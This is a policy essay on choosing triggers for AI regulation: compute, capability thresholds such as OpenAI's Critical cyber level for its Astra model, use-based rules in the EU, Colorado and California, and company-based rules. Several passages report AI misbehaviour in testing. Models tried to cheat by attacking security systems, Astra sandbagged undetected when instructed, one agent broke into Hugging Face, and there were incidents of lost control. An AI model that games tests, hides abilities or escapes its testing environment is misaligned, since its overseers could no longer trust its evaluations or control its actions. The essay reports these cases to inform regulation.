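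A company could avoid performance tests by comparing models' training compute instead. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top 10 by training compute when it was released. This definition would stop the category from growing with the industry, but a developer would need its rivals' secret compute figures to know whether its model was covered. The definition would also miss efficient models, perhaps including some of the Claude models that McCandlish described.

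All these relative definitions can stop covering an unchanged model as the field advances. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be just as dangerous after ten others had surpassed it. The Center for Data Innovation therefore wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and regularly update a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the harms these laws address.

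## Can a rule turn on a specific dangerous capability?

Rules based on specific dangerous capabilities already exist, but AI companies wrote most of them for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each company names capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and plans extra precautions for any model that has them. California now requires large developers to publish such a policy, so the companies' capability thresholds now have some legal force.

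### One threshold from start to finish

Building a capability trigger requires naming a harm, describing an ability that would enable it, choosing tests for that ability, setting the level that activates the rule, and specifying the duties that then apply. OpenAI's threshold for hacking is a good example because one of the company's models crossed it in 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For hacking, it focuses on attacks on military or industrial systems, or on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, tests can measure it, people could not already do the same damage with the tools of about 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

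OpenAI sets two levels for a model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software. A model is "High" if it can automate either complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if it can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

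OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. On that test, Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. On a hardened operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

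OpenAI still had to judge whether its evidence was enough, because the threshold requires exploits in "many" critical systems and the expert tests it described covered a browser and an operating system. It decided that Astra was Critical, which made the release slower and more expensive, so this finding is more believable than a finding that the model was safe would have been.

A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Under the framework, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified what the Critical safeguards are. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. It confirmed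 the level on 1 September and released the model two days later, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features.

The trigger led OpenAI to extend its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computation as the use being monitored. But the promised halt was fairly flexible. As the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out, the framework left the response to Critical models to be decided later. OpenAI therefore decided that Astra had crossed the threshold, wrote the safeguards this required, and judged them good enough in less than four weeks.

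### Three companies, three lists

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build similar products but do not agree on which abilities need a threshold. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 thresholds for Astra, though it said in August that it would revise the framework that sets them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

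| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical levels | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | A critical level and a lower "tracked" level, which also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Hacking | High and Critical levels | None | One critical level |
| Manipulating people | None since 2025 | None | One critical level, labelled exploratory |
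| AI doing AI research | High and Critical levels | One threshold | Two critical levels |
| Models acting against their developers' wishes | Under study, no threshold | One threshold, for sabotage | One tracked level, for stealth and awareness of its situation |

The most surprising gap is in Anthropic's column. Its policy contains no threshold for hacking, yet the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Developers can go beyond their own policies, but a gap like this would matter more in a statute, because regulators usually cannot demand precautions that the law does not require.

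Even where all three companies name the same danger, such as AI that speeds up AI research, they measure it differently. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that, for several months, produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is met if progress runs at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Google's lower level requires progress to be "substantially" faster than in the past, with no figure given.

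Anthropic's "double" is also a bigger jump than it sounds, because progress compounds. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation and make each operation three times as useful, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research a great deal but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays level. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

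The companies also need a baseline, since a model "helps" only compared with something else. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. Fixing the baseline in the past makes sense. If each new model were compared with the one released a month earlier, each would add only a little, and the public could eventually have dangerous tools without any model having crossed a threshold.

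Google's standard can still shift with competitors' releases after a model crosses its threshold. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of releasing the model is acceptable, it may consider whether rivals already offer equally capable models with few safeguards. If they do, Google's model can need fewer precautions.

### Thresholds that moved

Companies have dropped or weakened some thresholds and tightened others. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards when a model could survive and copy itself independently. Reaching that threshold would lead to more testing instead, because Anthropic no longer thought the ability was dangerous enough at the level it had first chosen. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework and into the company's ordinary rules on use. Google, by contrast, added its tracked levels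 in April 2026 to cover harm that is significant but not severe.

The largest change was to what happens after a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 the policy has separated the precautions Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic does not commit to taking the second set on its own. It reasons that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead in building a model that can automate AI research, or if all its competitors at that level have strong protections.

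This is an honest account of a real problem. It also supports legislation, since only a government can bind all competitors at once. Anthropic itself says that outside bodies with authority over every relevant developer could best put its recommendations into practice.

### What public law names

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk, and it names four risks that every signatory must assess:

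- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

In the Code, the EU names specific harms and asks signatories to look for other systemic risks too. Each developer sets its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do. METR (2025) drew mainly on this chapter for a sample company framework, which has a section for risk tiers.

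Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must cause the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. The definition does not list manipulation. It also seems to exclude a cyberattack that a person uses a model to plan and direct, because the model would be acting under human oversight, though the same attack would fit the EU's third category.

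These figures are far lower than the ones OpenAI set for itself. An incident that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but too small to count as severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*. Developers have responded to the mismatch by writing a second document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers its legal obligations and, unlike the *Preparedness Framework*, uses the compute thresholds in those laws. It also adopts the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

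Compute and revenue, rather than the definition in SB 53, determine which developers the law covers. A large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must follow its own published framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement the law, describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies power to check their claims. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic has revised its research threshold twice, which suggests how often such changes might happen.

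The White House's 2026 framework for evaluating frontier models is harder to assess because the administration did not publish its text. The June 2026 executive order makes tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" part of the decision on which models are covered. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that when the framework was nearly final in late July, it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the reviews were truly voluntary. Outsiders know that cyber capabilities matter but not what level of capability brings a model under the framework, so they cannot say whether any particular model is covered.

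Under a voluntary system, the government also learns only about the models that companies choose to mention. In August, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A company with a similar model could have chosen not to tell the administration.

### Finding out late

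A capability trigger gives developers much less notice than a compute trigger. OpenAI could have estimated Astra's training compute when it booked the chips, but it concluded that Astra might be Critical only after several days of testing a model that already existed.

Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level to get some warning. A model that reaches this threshold might cross the critical level before the next full assessment, so Google examines the model more closely and plans a response. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was badly placed, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason for moving it.

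Late notice is a bigger problem for some duties than for others. A developer can wait for test results before deciding who gets access to a model, but by then it is too late to train the model in a more secure building. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A legal duty like that would need a different trigger, because it would have to apply before anyone had measured the model's abilities.

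### How hard the tester tries

The result of a capability test also depends on how much effort testers put in. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of writing a working exploit on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 percent |
| 100 | 63 percent |
| 500 | 99 percent |

A tester who stops after ten attempts will probably report that a model cannot do a dangerous task that an attacker using the same model will almost certainly complete within 500 attempts. Better instructions, better tools and more time to reason can make a similar difference.

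Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though the company thought the risk of having seriously underestimated the models was low. Google acknowledges that outsiders may try much harder to draw out a dangerous ability than its own testers do, so it aims to make its tests conservative.

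A failed test therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability. Astra proved it could break out of the browser by doing so, but if it had failed, we would know only that those testers had not managed it with that much effort. A rule that applies once someone proves a model is dangerous would reward developers for testing badly. It is safer to apply the duties unless the developer can make a good case that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI took this approach in August, when it acted because it could not rule out the Critical level, and Anthropic's policy has required a similar case since 2024.

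Under this approach, showing that a model has not crossed a threshold gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

### A trial with people

Tests of a model alone can also overstate the danger, because a model that answers difficult questions about laboratory work may still be little help to someone doing that work. An uplift study directly measures how much AI helps by comparing people given access to it with people without it.

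*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is one of the most careful studies. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted five hands-on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet-only group.

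The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly reduced people's success or more than doubled it. If a law applied to any model that gave "significant" help, this result would not settle whether it covered these models, even if legislators had defined significant as a doubling. A larger trial would narrow the range, but it would cost more and take longer. The models in this trial are already well over a year old, and developers release new ones every few months.

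The trial is reassuring about what novices could do with the models of mid-2025. It provides much less evidence about skilled people or newer models, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons explicitly concerns a well-resourced team with recent PhDs.

### Models that notice the test

One concern with testing AI models is that they may behave better when they know they are being tested. OpenAI built a test in which a model faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment. GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or the difference may partly be that it was better at recognising a trap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that awareness of evaluations limits what the company's alignment results can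 show.

The greater worry for a capability trigger is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This is evidence that Astra can hide an ability, but not that it does so uninstructed. The *Preparedness Framework* tells testers to find a way around sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Choosing that limit requires the judgement that testing was supposed to replace.

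Outsiders also need the right version of the model to rerun a test, because the public version will often refuse. OpenAI's published hacking results came from a version with special access for defensive work. An outside laboratory that tested the public version would have measured its safeguards as well as its hacking ability.

In October 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do that much damage, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on some examples that Anthropic had withheld from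 the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

This is a fairly poor result for outside verification, since a reader of the public report would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did. It also means that the reassurance is temporary, since an argument that models are safe because they are weak has to be made again for every stronger model and will eventually fail.

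### Compute first, capability second

Despite these objections, a capability trigger is still much closer than a compute threshold to what lawmakers want to prevent. Performing 10^26 arithmetic operations does not in itself harm anyone. If better training methods let a developer build a model like Astra with a tenth of the compute, a compute threshold might miss it, but OpenAI's wording would still apply. It would also cover a specialised model that could do nothing but hack. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly describes capability thresholds as more closely linked to harm than compute and easier to measure than risk itself, which would require estimating how likely a disaster is. But it cautions that they can miss how people will use a system.

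This reply seems right about what to measure, but it does not settle which developers must test their models. Requiring every developer to test every model for weapons knowledge, hacking and sabotage would burden thousands of small firms whose models are plainly harmless. If developers could instead decide for themselves whether testing was worthwhile, the law would depend on those with the least reason to look for these capabilities.

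The usual compromise is to use two triggers in sequence. A compute threshold determines which developers must test their models, and what happens next depends on capability, because by then there is a model to examine. Heim and Koessler gave compute this initial role, and the Frontier Model Forum likewise considers it at best "an initial filter". California and the EU both use something close to this approach. A developer above the compute threshold has to assess its models for the dangers named in the law or the Code, and the results inform its safeguards.

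The combination still has the main weakness of its first stage, because a dangerous model trained with little compute may never reach the second. The EU can designate such a model, but only if officials hear about it, and California has no equivalent power.

The second stage has its own weakness, because the developer sets the level in both places. Two companies with equally dangerous models can be required to take different precautions because one wrote a stricter policy, and violations of a vague policy are harder to catch. A legislature could put a level such as OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking into the statute, but it would have to amend the statute whenever testers learned that the wording was wrong. It would probably do better to name the harms in the statute and have an agency set and revise the levels and tests. The agency would need staff who could tell whether exploits for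 a browser and an operating system satisfy the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems".

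## Can rules attach to how a system is used?

An employer that rejects applicants unfairly does the same harm whether it uses a leading model or a small program built only for hiring. Use-based rules therefore depend on the job a system does, and officials don't have to measure its breadth, training compute or most dangerous ability. The largest set of duties in the EU's AI Act works this way, as do new rules in Colorado and California that take effect on 1 January 2027.

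### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the law already requires an outside body to check that product. Or its purpose can appear in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- essential services and benefits, such as credit and public assistance
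- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The list covers only particular uses within each area. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must assess and reduce the risks, make sure the systems perform accurately and allow for human oversight.

Whether the rules apply depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider intends. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the evidence of that purpose is the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Terms of service that rule out hiring do not help a provider whose advertisements show the software ranking job applicants. The draft is not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

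A system on the list is exempt under Article 6(3) if it has only a minor role in the decision. It must do one of four things:

- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level
- improve work that a person has already finished, without changing the outcome
- look for patterns or anomalies in past decisions, such as inconsistent marking by a teacher
- prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant law

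The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, but a system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how well they will do a job.

### From a CV-screening tool to a legal status

Suppose a company sells a program that reads CVs, scores each applicant out of 100 against the job description and shows a recruiter the top five. The brochure promises that a human always makes the final choice. The company can work out the program's status in four steps:

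1. Is it an AI system? Yes, because it infers the scores from the CVs.
2. What is its intended purpose? The brochure says it screens applicants.
3. Is that purpose on the list? Yes. Point 4(a) of Annex III includes systems intended to analyse and filter job applications and to evaluate candidates.
4. Does an exemption apply? No. A score is an evaluation of a particular person, so the program does more than prepare for one. It also profiles applicants, which rules out every exemption.

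The program is high-risk despite the promise about the human, because the European Commission reasons that a person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for. A provider also can't avoid the high-risk label by splitting the program into harmless-looking modules, because the draft treats modules that work together on a listed use as one system.

Fairly small changes to the product do change the answer, as the Commission's examples show.

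| What the software does | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Scores or ranks applicants | High-risk |
| Searches job sites and CV databases for people who meet set criteria, and makes a shortlist | High-risk |
| Organises CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
| Helps an applicant tailor a CV to a job | Not on the list |

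The second and third rows are hard to distinguish. A recruiter who searches the database for five years' experience and a nursing degree also gets a shortlist. If the database puts the best matches first, it is ranking people. A provider would be unwise to rely on the exemption without checking how the database orders results.

### The same tool in Colorado and California

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, covers software based on what it does in practice as well as what its maker sells it for. It applies to automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone's education, employment, housing, finances, insurance, health care or essential government services. To meet that test, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

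Most of the duties fall on the organisation that makes the decision. It has to tell people beforehand that it uses such technology. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain it and the technology's role in it. That person can then correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

California's rules under its privacy law set a higher bar. The technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It does not meet this test if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules also exempt businesses below all three thresholds in the privacy law, which include about $28 million in annual revenue and data on 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado has no size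 threshold and covers non-profits.

If the recruiter with the CV program understands the scores, reads the applications and sometimes overrules the ranking, the program is still high-risk in the EU. It is probably covered in Colorado too, because the ranking still affects who gets hired, but probably not in California. An employer can therefore avoid California's rules by giving a person a real say in the decision, which may be what the regulators wanted. However, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether the recruiter studied the file or just clicked "approve".

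To handle this problem, the Colorado Attorney General's draft rules of October 2026 presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and it is "consistent with the outcome". The employer can rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption treats correlation as causation.

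He has a point. Suppose the program recommends rejecting 90 percent of applicants, and a recruiter who looks at the scores but ignores them also rejects 90 percent. If the recruiter's decisions are unrelated to the program's recommendations, the two will still match for 82 percent of applicants by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The presumption would apply to all of those decisions.

The rule still seems reasonable. Only the employer has evidence of how it made the decision, and an employer that cannot rebut the presumption mostly has to explain the decision and offer a review. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

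### A ban on one use

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

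The AI Act's new ban covers an app built to undress people in photographs because of its purpose, so officials don't have to assess the underlying model. According to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), other systems are also illegal if their design or capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes, and they lack adequate safeguards. Officials assessing an ordinary image generator therefore have to judge what it can do and how well its safeguards work, but not whether it is general. A narrow photo editor and a chatbot that also makes pictures face the same test.

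People and organisations that use a system break the ban only if they use it to make this material. A newspaper that illustrates articles with an image generator is not responsible for the generator's weak safeguards, although the company that sells it may be.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement. But these sites advertise exactly what they do, so the legal definition should be easy to apply to them. If they are still accessible in a year, the more likely reason is that their operators are hard to reach because they are anonymous or outside the EU.

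### Why the EU and Colorado pulled back

The EU's duties for uses in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Colorado passed its first law on high-risk AI in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. Most of this trouble had causes other than the use-based triggers.

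In the EU, the duties were postponed partly because they depend on whether a use counts as high-risk. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on what counts by 2 February 2026 but published only a draft, on 19 May, less than eleven weeks before the duties were due to start. That delay played a key role in speeding the postponement through, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The part of the draft on Annex III alone runs to almost 150 pages, so deciding which uses count as high-risk was evidently a lot of work.

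The technical standards were also late. They would set out how a provider can show, for example, that its system is accurate enough. Providers would have needed them whatever triggered the duties. More than 110 businesses had also lobbied for a two-year pause. The same amendment added the nudification ban, which suggests that legislators still believed in rules about uses.

In Colorado the main complaint was about the duties. When Polis signed the 2024 law, he criticised its "complex compliance regime", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) recounts. Industry opposed the law, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The replacement dropped mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

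The trigger changed much less. The 2024 law applied to systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision. The new law refers to material influence and has a longer list of exclusions, from spell-checkers to fraud prevention, but its trigger still depends on the kind of decision.

The trigger did contribute to the opposition in another way, by applying the rules to far more organisations. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP affects a few AI developers, whereas a rule about hiring and lending affects employers, landlords and banks throughout the economy. Heavy duties that a leading laboratory could easily afford cause serious political opposition when they also apply to a housing charity.

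### How well can companies and outsiders apply it?

A provider can tell in advance whether the EU's rules apply, because it writes the brochure that determines the system's intended purpose. Employers in Colorado have less certainty, because they must notify applicants before using the technology but learn only afterwards whether its output was consistent with the hiring outcome. Cautious employers will probably post a notice whenever they use any scoring tool.

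The rules are simple for typical products but complicated for borderline ones, where someone has to decide how much a system contributes to a decision. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Colorado's Attorney General first proposed two rival standards for judging this and asked the public to choose between them.

Outsiders can check a product's stated purpose by reading its advertising, which is far easier than checking a secret compute figure, but they can't easily check what happens inside a personnel department. In their study of null compliance in New York City, Lucas Wright and colleagues found that only 18 of 391 employers had posted the required audit reports. Each employer could decide for itself that its software played too small a part in hiring for the requirement to apply.

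### A model sold for any purpose

The biggest difficulty for a use-based law is a product with no particular use. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, set no separate duties for general-purpose models. The developer of a model that could write poems, fix code or rank job applicants could have said that it intended none of the listed uses. A small firm that built a hiring tool on the model would then have been responsible for a system whose training data and weaknesses it could not inspect.

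EU legislators tried several solutions. Under a November 2021 draft from the Council, which represents the member states, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the Act. By December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, the Council wanted to apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for listed purposes, unless the provider had excluded all such uses in good faith. The European Parliament proposed separate duties for foundation models in June 2023. The final Act followed the Parliament in regulating the model itself, through the category in Article 3(63).

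The 2026 draft guidelines bring back something close to the Council's idea for finished products. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. A chatbot advertised for "any task at work" could therefore count as high-risk because it can rank job applicants. The test depends mainly on how broadly the provider markets the system, which is much easier to establish than how much it can do.

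Developers have a strong incentive to exclude the listed uses, but doing so can shift legal obligations to someone less able to meet them. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. An employer with 30 staff that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants might have to show that a model built by OpenAI or Google is accurate enough for hiring. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when the obligations shift in this way.

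Colorado's solution is easier on the employer. The law exempts a chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. An employer that uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway probably loses the exemption, since it intends that use. It then has to notify people, explain its decisions and offer a review, but it can do all of this without access to the model's training data.

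None of this helps much against deliberate misuse. Someone who plans to use a chatbot to attack a hospital's computers will not write an honest statement of intended purpose, and the attack is already a crime. The nudification ban avoids this problem by making providers responsible for foreseeable misuse, but legislators could do that only because they knew which misuse they wanted to prevent.

Use-based rules can also start too late. The EU's high-risk duties begin when a provider puts a system on the market or into service, so they would not have applied to the agent that broke into Hugging Face during testing. Using a model to help build its successor is also outside Annex III, because AI research is not one of the eight areas listed there. In Colorado, that research would not count as a consequential decision about anyone. Legislators could add AI research to a list of uses, but they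 would then be regulating an activity inside a company rather than the use of a product.

### Can existing law deal with the harm?

Defenders of use-based rules can reply that older laws already apply to most real harms, wherever the model came from. An employer that discriminates is liable whether it relied on a chatbot, a spreadsheet or a prejudiced manager. Courts can apply such laws without determining what kind of model was involved.

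Colorado's legislators accepted much of this argument. Their law preserves claims under discrimination, consumer protection and product liability law, and using automated technology is not a defence to those claims. It also leaves some sectors largely to their existing regulators. Insurers that follow the state's rules on algorithms are deemed to comply with the law, medical devices under federal oversight are exempt, and lenders can rely on the notice that federal credit law already requires if it contains the same information.

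The reply is strongest where both the victim and the decision-maker can be identified, as in hiring or lending. Even there, people rarely sue over a decision if they do not know that software influenced it. The notices under Colorado's new law help with that, which makes the older laws more useful.

It is weaker for the developers of general models. Under Colorado's new law, a developer is liable in a discrimination case only if the employer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. A developer that forbids using its system for hiring is therefore fairly safe, and the employer faces the claim. That may be fair for one bad hiring decision, but it gives the developer little reason to fix a bias that affects thousands of employers.

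Liability also works poorly for very large harms. A company with $200 million in assets cannot pay for $1 billion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Compensation after a mass-casualty attack also comes too late for the people killed. Existing law probably covers most everyday harms from AI, but the compute and capability rules mainly target the rare disasters that it handles worst.

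## Can rules attach to the company or the activity instead of the model?

Some risks from AI arise inside the company that builds it, before there is a product to classify or a use to regulate. Lawmakers can address these risks by regulating companies based on their size or spending, or by regulating activities such as using AI to build better AI. California already uses revenue to decide which developers have heavier duties. Rules triggered by AI doing AI research are still proposals, but legislators in Sacramento and Washington put forward several in late 2026.

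### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for entity-based rules, which are triggered by facts about a company. It proposes such rules only for developers of the most advanced AI, which it compares to banks. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so many financial rules apply to the bank itself. By contrast, regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a maker's actions rarely make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. The comparison with AI developers rests on three premises: a system's danger depends on much more than the underlying model, legal criteria for models quickly become outdated, and regulators can identify the few relevant firms by their heavy research spending.

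The premise about models is well supported. What an AI system can do depends partly on the software around it, which can give a model tools or set hundreds of copies to work on one task, and partly on how much computation the company uses to run it. It can also depend on other models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might look fairly safe alone, but the agent could get the knowledge from the weaker model. Other risks have little to do with any model's properties. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

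A weak testing environment is a problem with the company, and it affects every model the company tests there. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI are an example. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to secure and monitor its testing. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has acknowledged 79 incidents involving lost control of models or access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

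However, this supports regulating a company's conduct more than using the company as the trigger. A law could cover any developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, then regulate its security, hiring checks and internal use of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid would bring many of the same benefits. The premise also fits poorly with their focus on big spenders, because if much of a system's ability comes from the surrounding software and the computation used to run it, a small firm can add that ability to a model that someone else paid to train.

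Their second premise, that model criteria become outdated quickly, has held up well. They pointed to OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding within months but probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. They also asked whether a compute rule should cover a model below the threshold if an AI system above the threshold discovered its design.

A threshold based on a company's spending avoids that question. It also holds up better as training methods improve. Better methods make it cheaper to match last year's best model, but they don't necessarily shrink the leading companies' budgets, because those companies can spend the savings on building a better model. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, but a sensible spending threshold would almost certainly still cover the company. Dollar thresholds do become outdated as the industry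 grows, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the firms at the frontier change more slowly than their models and are easier for legislators without technical training to follow.

### Cheap dangers and harmless big spenders

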